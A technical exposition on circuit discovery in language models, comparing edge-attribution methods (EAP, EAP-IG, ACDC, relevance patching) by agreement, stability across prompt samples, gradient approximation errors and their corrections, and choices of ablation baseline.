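The methods described so far rank the three edges of the made-up network in four different orders. Their rankings also differ on real models, but how much depends on the measure of agreement and on which edges are compared. A single method can also rank edges differently on a new sample of prompts, which limits what a comparison between two methods can show.

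### Four measures of agreement

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. It equals 1 when one method's scores rise in a straight line with the other's, and a few edges with very large scores can dominate it. Kendall correlation ignores the sizes and looks only at the order. It goes through every pair of edges and checks whether both methods put the same edge of the pair first:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

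Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the two methods rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. Top-$n$ overlap is the share of one method's $n$ highest edges that are also among the other's $n$ highest. The Jaccard index compares two finished circuits, which may differ in size. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

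These measures can rank methods differently. In the invented example below, method P finds the two strong edges but ranks the four weak ones in reverse order, while method Q ranks the weak edges correctly but misses the strongest edge.

| Edge | Exact score | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
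| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Pearson with exact** | | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| **Kendall with exact** | | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| **Top-2 overlap** | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Top-4 overlap** | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

P wins on Pearson correlation and on the top two edges, while Q wins on Kendall correlation and on the top four.

When two circuits partly overlap, their Jaccard index is lower than their overlap. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index expected by chance also rises with circuit size. It is about 0.005 for two random circuits that each contain 1% of a model's edges, and about 0.18 if each contains 30%.

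### Gradient estimates against exact patching

In an early close comparison of this kind, Hanna and colleagues scored every edge of GPT-2 small on six tasks with exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG. Their results resemble the invented example. EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP's ranking had a significantly higher Kendall correlation with the exact ranking than EAP-IG's did. They measured top-$n$ overlap up to $n = 400$, and EAP-IG had the larger overlap only up to about $n = 50$.

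Pearson correlation can be high even when the scores are inaccurate. A method that doubled every exact score would still have a correlation of 1. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the exact values than EAP's, and both methods' errors were much larger than the difference between them.

Kendall correlation has the opposite weakness, because it mostly reflects how well a method orders edges that no small circuit would contain. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and only 0.3% of them include one of the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues give this as their reason for setting the measure aside, and they attribute EAP-IG's more faithful circuits to its better ranking of the few edges that matter most. This explanation is plausible, but their largest circuits contained 1,000 edges or more, and beyond the first 50 edges EAP-IG had no general advantage in overlap with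 exact patching.

The agreement task shows how much a single edge can matter. EAP underrated the edge from the embedding to the first MLP (MLP 0), and its circuits failed at sizes up to 1,000 edges. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but Hanna and colleagues found EAP's circuit quite unfaithful and the exact-patching and EAP-IG circuits quite faithful.

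If a circuit leaves out the edge from the embedding to MLP 0, the faithfulness test gives that MLP the embedding of "key" when the sentence contains "keys". The MLP's output then carries information about the wrong noun to every later node that reads from it, even along edges that the circuit includes. Top-$n$ overlap and the Jaccard index count this edge as one difference among hundreds.

Overlap with circuits found by hand can be just as misleading. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0. The corresponding circuit for the task involving the years of a war reached 51%.

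### Methods against each other

For larger models, researchers usually compare the faster methods with one another instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy from an earlier sequence, so after a prompt like "A B C D … A B C", with random words in place of the letters, the model should predict "D". Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG had Jaccard indices between 0.28 and 0.60 with circuits from ACDC. If the circuits were equal in size, they shared between 44% and 75% of their edges.

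Some of this disagreement may come from how the methods select edges. ACDC tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals, while the gradient methods in this comparison keep the highest-scoring edges, even if those edges don't connect. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of matched size recovered 79 to 99%.

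EAP-IG and relevance patching disagree even more. Li and Subramani compared them on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, scoring heads and whole MLPs instead of edges. The two methods' scores on the same example had an average Spearman correlation (Pearson correlation computed on ranks) of 0.36. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the nodes that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

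The two methods favour different kinds of node. Both select more MLPs than their share of the graph would suggest, but EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma 2 models are almost entirely MLPs (93.5% and 98.5%). Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLPs among its 234 nodes, and a top-10% circuit has about 23 nodes, so a circuit made almost entirely of MLPs must contain most of them whatever the task. This probably explains much of the overlap between tasks.

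Rankings can also disagree about one particular group of heads. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small uses name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the subject, John. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that EAP gave the S-inhibition heads low scores and failed to recover all of them when it kept only a small circuit. The paper's hybrid method uses EAP to discard only the lowest-scoring edges, then trains masks on the rest. It kept four S-inhibition heads, numbers 3 and 9 in layer 7 and numbers 6 and 10 in layer 8.

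Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the heads' cooperative role. S-inhibition heads act by changing what other heads do, so each may seem unimportant when scored alone. But the study doesn't compare EAP's scores for these heads with exact patching, so it can't show whether the gradient underestimates a large effect or each head's individual effect is small because the others do the same work. A better gradient estimate would help only in the first case, since in the second even exact scores would rank the heads too low. With circuits that left out about 94% of the edges, the hybrid had an accuracy of 0.76 against the hand-made circuit for this task, compared with 0.70 for EAP and 0.77 for mask training alone. It took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 for EAP and 2,921 for mask training. The case study covers one task on one model.

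### New samples from the same data

An edge's score is an average over prompts, so it changes with the sample of prompts, but all these comparisons use a single ranking per method for each task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts, using exact scores for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and the comparison of years. For many edges, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Exact scores involve no gradient approximation, so this variation comes from the model and the prompts. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

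An average over many prompts is more reliable than a score from a single prompt, because its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Over 1,000 prompts, the error is about 1.6% of the mean for an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean, and about 3% for an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean. Errors this small hardly affect the rank of an edge that scores ten times as high as the next one, but they can decide which edges enter the circuit near the cutoff, where many scores are nearly equal.

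Méloux and colleagues then tested how much the finished circuits change. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task. Each sample is the same size as the original dataset and is drawn from it at random, so the same prompt can appear more than once. They also tried new datasets from the same generator, and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits for the five combinations they tested in all three ways.

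| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The averages across all combinations, including the agreement task, were 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Agreement was the most stable task, and all 100 of its bootstrap circuits on GPT-2 small were identical.

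Bootstrap samples gave much less stable circuits than new datasets did, which is odd because, in theory, an average varies about as much between bootstrap samples as between fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take the low bootstrap figures as evidence of sensitivity to limited data, but the runs seem to have differed in some other way too. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The bootstrap figures for the Llama models on this task therefore come mostly from circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour, and such circuits may be less stable than those that do.

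ACDC's circuits also vary between samples, even though it uses real patches instead of approximating them with gradients. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* drew three sets of prompts for each of five conditions, which differed in how common the copied words were in the training data. The mean Jaccard index between circuits from the same condition fell from 0.795 in Pythia-70m to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b.

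The Jaccard index falls with model size partly because of the size of the circuits. ACDC kept 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest, so random circuits of the same sizes would have indices of about 0.18 and 0.014. The observed index is about 4 times the chance level in the smallest model and 27 times in the largest. The raw index therefore can't show whether larger models have less stable circuits.

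A more accurate score may reduce the variation. Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from sets of about 10,000 and compared the six possible pairs of circuits at each circuit size, separately for each sentence template, on four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, which Wu and colleagues credit to the order-preservation theorem. The six pairs contain less information than six independent comparisons because each sample appears in three of them.

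### Rephrased prompts

Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits relatively little in the table above, but Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, all for the same task but written in several templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

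The two results may be compatible because the studies averaged differently. Méloux and colleagues averaged the edge scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit. If some prompts use one set of edges and the rest use another, the average can reflect both sets and still change little between datasets. Choosing a separate circuit for each prompt keeps the two sets apart.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this kind of mixing by deliberately combining two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task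 and 0.12 on addition. The single circuit that EAP-IG found from an equal mixture of the two datasets scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in the separate circuits. 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Each of the three circuits contained the top 5% of the model's edges, so the mixed circuit was no larger than the others. A stable and faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms that no single prompt uses together.

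Rai and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms within one task. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing, for example, the number of names or the sentence structure, and tested whether a circuit from one variant stayed faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. They counted a transfer as failed only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the variation they found by bootstrapping the test prompts.

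Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for the seven that failed both ways. But overlap and transfer fell together for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the variants asked about entities at different positions in the prompt. Circuits for neighbouring positions had indices of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an index of 0.41. The circuit for the first position lost 0.66 of its faithfulness when tested on the eighth.

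These results weaken the idea that each task has one circuit. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in countless ways. In one of their cases, patching a circuit found on another prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. But 43 pairs in the study by Rai and colleagues did transfer both ways, so a change of wording doesn't always require a new circuit.

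Training a model to use fewer nonzero weights might make it reuse one circuit for all templates of a task. Wu and colleagues tested this on sparse models trained to write code. Circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, in one case by a comparable amount. The sparser models may therefore just have used more of their parts for several purposes.

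### Circuits for single examples

Circuits for single prompts can also look stable because their nodes are coarse. Li and Subramani measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of nodes that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, the median share across models and tasks was 88.6% for heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they scored individual neurons inside the MLPs instead. Relevance patching gave similar figures, 78.4% and 4.5%.

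The first figure is weak evidence for a single stable circuit for each task, because the recurring nodes are mostly not specific to the task. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy each task lost when they disabled its own circuit and when they disabled the circuits of the other five tasks. With EAP-IG, disabling the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more on average. A circuit that contains most of a model's MLPs will recur on almost any prompt, and disabling it will damage almost any task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but very few of their neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

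Coverage also depends on the threshold. When a node had to appear in every prompt's circuit rather than in half of them, the qualifying nodes covered only 38.5% of the average circuit of heads and MLPs. The general pattern held across the circuit sizes tested.

### Which changes matter?

The Jaccard index weights all edges equally. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 150 have an index of 0.6 whether they differ in their weakest edges or their strongest. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at which edges differ and how those differences affect the output.

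Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for the task with the years by varying the data, the scoring method and several other settings. They then counted how often each edge appeared. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Their list of the most frequent edges includes four that appear in more than 80%, although a caption gives the number as seven. The most frequent edge, at 91.5%, runs from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits. The methods thus agree fairly well on which edges to leave out, and on a few to include.

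How often an edge appears is an imperfect measure of its importance, though. The edge from the embedding to MLP 0 was in only 55% of these circuits, yet its absence ruined EAP's agreement circuit, and Hanna and colleagues describe it as often crucial. A pipeline that omits this edge nearly half the time may have a problem even if its circuits agree on most other edges.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests how the changes affect the output. Of the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, 57 to 82% (depending on the model) were in all three samples for each condition. Of the edges that appeared in a single condition, only 1 to 2% were stable across samples. Adding these single-condition edges to the shared edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by, on average, 81 to 97% as much as on the condition they came from, which suggests that they don't mainly handle words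 of a particular frequency.

This suggests that many weak edges can substitute for one another, though a circuit still seems to need some of them. The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Adding edges shared by most of the conditions raised the share to at least 99% in every model except the smallest, while equal numbers of random edges contributed 1 to 3%. A circuit seems to need enough edges from a fairly large pool of useful ones, and the sample of prompts influences which of them it includes.

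Even here the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The study attributes the gap to the larger size of the rarer-word circuits, which contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. Swapping some weak edges for others is harmless only if the new circuit does equally well on the prompts the researcher cares about.

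### When do two methods really differ?

Because each method's circuits vary, a difference between two methods' circuits doesn't necessarily mean that the methods rank different edges highly. In the bootstrap test, EAP-IG's circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 with each other. If EAP-IG and another method had an index of 0.6 on one sample of prompts for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, that would be weak evidence that their rankings favor different edges.

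A fairer test runs both methods on the same samples of prompts. It compares how much the two methods overlap on each sample with how much each method overlaps with itself across samples. If the methods agree less with each other on the same prompts than each does with itself on different prompts, sampling is unlikely to explain the difference.

By this standard, the Pythia results differ by model. In Pythia-70m, ACDC's circuits had an index of 0.795 with one another, and no index between ACDC and a gradient method exceeded 0.60, so the methods seem to select different edges. In Pythia-1.4b, ACDC's index with itself was only 0.385. The lowest index between methods in any of the Pythia models was 0.28, so ACDC's index with another method was at most about 0.1 lower than its index with itself. An index of 0.23 between EAP-IG and relevance patching is hard to attribute to sampling, because each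 method chose largely the same heads and MLPs from one prompt to the next.

The evidence for some differences between EAP variants is weaker. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the gradient method, how scores were averaged and which baseline value replaced an activation. They compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the indirect object task the lowest Jaccard index was 0.071, which they take as evidence that the variants do not converge. But the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and 0.071 corresponds to one shared edge out of 14 distinct edges. The circuits' outputs also disagreed with the full model's on 69% or more of the prompts. EAP-IG's circuits for the same model and task had an average index of 0.34 across bootstrap samples. On the agreement task, where the bootstrap index was 0.69, the seven configurations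 had indices of 0.53 or higher.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. GPT-2 small on the agreement task is the only one of their eight combinations of model and task that passes. A fixed minimum doesn't account for circuit size or the strength of the edges that change. Hanna and colleagues would prefer a measure that weights each edge by its score, and encourage researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits.

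A perfectly stable ranking can still be wrong. If an important edge is saturated on most prompts, EAP will give it a low score in every sample. Averaging over more prompts reduces random variation but does not correct this error.

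## Why do gradient scores miss the true effect, and can they be corrected?

A gradient score can be far from the exact score even when both use the same prompts. When Syed and colleagues compared the two for the edges of the small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores. They took the best-fitting line's slope of 0.53 as a sign that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. But two equally spread-out sets of scores with this correlation would also give a slope of about a half, so EAP could just as well be overestimating some edges and underestimating others.

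### The error as a Taylor series

EAP assumes that the metric $M$ changes at a constant rate as an edge's activation moves from its clean to its counterfactual value. A Taylor series separates this assumption from the error it causes. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, let $d = z_u - z'_u$ be the difference between the two activations. The exact score is then

$$s(e) = d^{\top}\nabla_v M \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H_v\, d \;+\; R$$

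The first term is the EAP score. $H_v$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$, and it describes the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. $R$ contains all the higher-order terms. Doubling the size of the patch doubles the EAP score but quadruples the curvature term, so large patches tend to have larger relative errors.

Curvature can make gradient scores rank two edges in the wrong order. In this made-up case, both activations are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input.

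| Edge | Contribution to $M$ | EAP score | Curvature term | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $1.5a - 0.5a^2$ | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| E | $0.2a + 0.3a^2$ | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

EAP ranks E first, although D has twice the effect. As the activations fall from 1 to 0, D's contribution drops slowly and then faster, while E's drops fast and then levels off. Syed and colleagues gradually patched an edge whose EAP score was among the most extreme, and found a curve like E's with the sign reversed. The logit difference rose and then flattened, so EAP overestimated the rise.

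### Where the curvature comes from

The residual stream only adds vectors, so the curvature has to come from the nodes and the normalisation of their inputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured how much a single nonlinearity contributes. In Pythia-410M, the median relative error was 35% for MLP neurons patched before their activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it.

**Attention.** The softmax function turns a head's attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that when only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose a token's attention score is 5 higher than that of its only competitor, which gives it a weight of 0.993. If the patch lowers the gap to −1, the weight falls by 0.72, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.04. EAP therefore underestimates edges into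 queries and keys when the clean attention is concentrated. It can also overestimate them, as when the gap starts at 0 and falls to −6. The weight then falls by 0.50, but the gradient predicts a fall of 1.5.

The gradient can also vanish when several tokens share the attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient for the attention score $a_j$ as

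$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $w_j$ is the token's attention weight and $g_j$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with that weight. If two tokens with the same information each have a weight of about 0.5, their $g$ values are equal and every other weight is close to 0, so the gradient is close to 0 for both. This is correct for a change to one score, because the other token takes over. But an edge into the query affects both scores at once and may move the attention to a third token, in which case EAP misses a real effect. Edin and colleagues found tokens sharing attention in this way on every input they tested.

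**Normalisation.** The model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before a node reads it. Suppose the vector is (1, 0), normalisation divides it by its length, and $M$ is the first coordinate of the result. Replacing the vector with (0, 1) lowers $M$ from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is 0, because normalisation cancels any stretching and a slight turn barely changes the first coordinate. EAP can therefore underrate an edge that supplies most of a node's input. This may partly explain why it underrates the edge from the embedding to MLP 0. Most edges supply only a small part of the input, so normalisation should matter less for them.

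**MLPs.** The GELU function passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. If an edge's patch lowers a neuron's input from 1 to −3, the neuron's output falls by about 0.85, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 4.3, so EAP overrates the edge. If the patch raises the input from −3 to 1, the gradient estimate is almost zero, so EAP underrates the edge. An edge into an MLP of GPT-2 small feeds 3,072 neurons, so its total error depends on how many of them switch on or off.

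EAP also double-counts the effect of a patch on a product when both factors depend on the patched activation. Relevance patching avoids this error by giving each factor half the credit. In an example from Edin and colleagues, one input feeds both a query and a key, and the gradient estimate of the change is 360 when the true change is 180. Patching an edge that ends at a query doesn't cause this error in the query-key product, because the key stays the same. EAP can still overrate edges into earlier nodes, or into MLPs that multiply two signals.

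When a node raises the metric directly but lowers it through later nodes, the two effects partly cancel, so a small error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if the direct effect is 3.0 and the indirect effect is −2.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.06, and underestimating it by 5% raises the total to 0.34. Edges into intermediate nodes can have this problem, but edges into the logits can't, because they have only one route to the output.

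### Corrections for particular failures

AtP\* corrects attribution patching, the node version of EAP, for saturated attention and for cancellation. For queries and keys, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the counterfactual value and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the first attention example, this replaces the predicted change of 0.04 with the true change of 0.72. Recomputing the softmax for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

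The correction for cancellation repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect above runs through one layer, blocking that layer gives 3.0, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.06. Adding the absolute values and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.33. The true effect is 0.2, so the score is still inaccurate, but the node is less likely to be left off the list of candidates for exact patching.

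Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt about a city and its country, the attention fix recovered most of the queries and keys that uncorrected gradient scores had missed. Blocking layers recovered some important neurons. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to depend on the prompt. They describe an extension to edges, but tested only nodes.

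Edin and colleagues tested their correction, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), on edges. GIM softens the attention weights during the backward pass and handles normalisation and products the same way relevance patching does. It needs the same number of passes as EAP. For each of 11 combinations of model and task, they averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. When they chose edges by signed score, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG when they chose edges by absolute score.

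GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it isn't necessarily accurate for single components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM increased the error on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 comparisons.

### A second-order correction

The same study, published in June 2026, estimates the curvature term and uses it to correct the score. The curvature has to include the whole network's response after the patch. In three families of models, this full curvature differed from the curvature of a neuron's own activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

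Multiplying $H_v$ by a vector takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require writing out the matrix. A high ratio of the curvature term to the first-order score suggests that the score may be inaccurate. The ratio is 1.0 for edge D and about 0.4 for edge E. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose relative error was over 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

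One correction is not enough when the gradient changes sharply during the patch. For the attention weight that falls by 0.72, it raises the estimate from 0.04 to only 0.16. Splitting the patch into five steps, with a new gradient and curvature at each one, gives an estimate of 0.74. The table shows the study's results for the five heads with the largest effects. It gives the mean error as a percentage of the range of true scores.

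| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

Curvature may not explain the errors that remain in the last two rows. Averaging the gradient along a single head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, whatever the curvature. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

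In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names. Its true effect of 0.77 is the seventh largest, but attribution patching scored it at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised its score to 0.40 and its rank to 12th. Across all heads, the Kendall correlation with the true ranking was almost unchanged (0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after), so the correction mainly helps with a few heads whose scores were far too low.

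It is unclear whether one extra backward pass is enough to correct edge scores. All edges into a node share one gradient, but each needs its own product with the curvature matrix. The study describes a version that needs less compute because it moves all components at once, but this brings their interactions into the correction. In the earlier example $M = ab + 0.7c$, EAP's scores of 1, 1 and 0.7 are already exact, but this version would change them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The reported 5.8 seconds for GPT-2 small, compared with 1.6 for EAP, can hardly include a separate product for each of 32,491 edges on 100 examples.

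The study computed separate edge corrections for its test of circuits. With five steps, these corrections gave more faithful circuits than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six combinations of model and task, whether edges were ranked by signed or absolute score. The exception was the indirect object task in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG did much better on signed scores. The study did not compare the corrected edge scores with exact ones, so its evidence on accuracy comes from heads, neurons and other components.

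### Learning the errors from exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, from October 2026, introduces GUIDED-AP, which corrects gradient scores without calculating the curvature. It patches some components exactly, measures the errors in their gradient scores, and uses those errors to correct the scores of the other components.

On a single prompt, the score errors for many neurons in a layer have the same sign. GUIDED-AP exactly patches a sample of neurons with high, middling and low scores, then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score. It uses the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the highest scores. With 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this took one to two seconds per layer and lowered the mean error by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the highest scores.

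Despite this gain, the correction does little to improve the ranking of neurons. It adds the same number to the score of every unmeasured neuron, so their order by signed score doesn't change. The ten most important neurons were also nearly always in the top ten without the correction.

The method for many prompts is more relevant to circuits, which researchers usually choose by average scores. It measures the error in each head's score on a set of calibration prompts, then adds the head's mean error to its average score on new prompts. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this lowered the error of the averages by 75 to 79%. The study estimates that, where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But it raised the error by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B and gave no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. One likely reason is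 that the calibration favours prompts on which a head has a high score, and the head's errors on those prompts may be unusual.

GUIDED-AP has been tested on neurons and heads, but not on edges. According to the study, a low error in estimating each component's effect separately also does not imply a faithful circuit, because a circuit test changes many components at once. Edin and colleagues' results on the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B support this. Exact patching has no approximation error, yet its circuits were less faithful with signed scores, scoring 1.21 on their measure, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG and 2.02 for GIM.

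## Which baseline value should replace an edge's activation?

All the corrections described so far are meant to bring estimates closer to the exact score, but that score depends on the baseline value, which until now has nearly always come from a counterfactual input. Using zero or a mean as the baseline instead can change an edge's exact score on the same prompt.

In EAP, the baseline value affects only one factor of the product. If $b_u$ is the baseline value for node $u$, the score becomes

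$$\hat{s}(e) = (z_u - b_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M(\text{clean})$$

and the gradient is the same as before. EAP-IG over activations can start its path from any $b_u$. EAP-IG over inputs needs another input to blend with the clean one, so it has no equally direct version for zero or a mean activation.

### What each value removes

Suppose a model's output is $P + Q$, where each term is the contribution of one edge. $P$ is 5 on every input. $Q$ is 1 on the clean input and −1 on the counterfactual input, so it averages 0 over a set with equal numbers of both.

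| Baseline value | Effect of replacing $P$ | Effect of replacing $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 2 |

A zero baseline measures everything an edge adds to the output, including the part that never varies. A mean baseline measures how far the edge's contribution on this input is from its usual level. A counterfactual baseline measures the edge's share of the difference between two inputs, here 6 − 4 = 2. All three rows are correct measurements of different quantities, and only the zero baseline ranks $P$ above $Q$.

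*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits an activation into its mean over reference inputs and the current input's deviation from that mean. Replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. A counterfactual activation keeps the mean but replaces the clean input's deviation with that of another input. This is why replacing $Q$ with the counterfactual has twice the effect of replacing it with the mean.

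A mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. The mean of $Q$ over clean inputs only is 1, so replacing $Q$ with it changes nothing. In the agreement task, a mean over sentences with plural subjects would still encode that the subject is plural. The prompts in the reference set therefore have to differ in the detail under study.

A resampled value is the activation from another prompt drawn at random from the same set. In the example, it leaves $Q$ unchanged half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half, so the average effect is 1. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with activations from 15 other prompts. On average this removed a layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effect varied greatly between replacements, so a single draw is unreliable.

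Gaussian noise can be used in two ways. The older method adds it to the embeddings of some words and lets the change spread through the model. The noise level determines how much information is removed, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a level slightly below the one in the original experiments can let the model recover the right answer. The other method replaces an activation with a random draw from a Gaussian that matches the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of the real activations, but not the correlations between coordinates.

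### Optimal ablation

A researcher can also fit the baseline value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done without a component, and choose the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, a),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $f(x; a)$ is its prediction when the activation is fixed at $a$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of task prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the KL divergence. $a^{*}$ has no formula, so the search for it starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. For $P + Q$ with squared error as the loss, the fitted constants are 5 and 0, the same as the means, but in a nonlinear model the fitted constants and the means generally differ.

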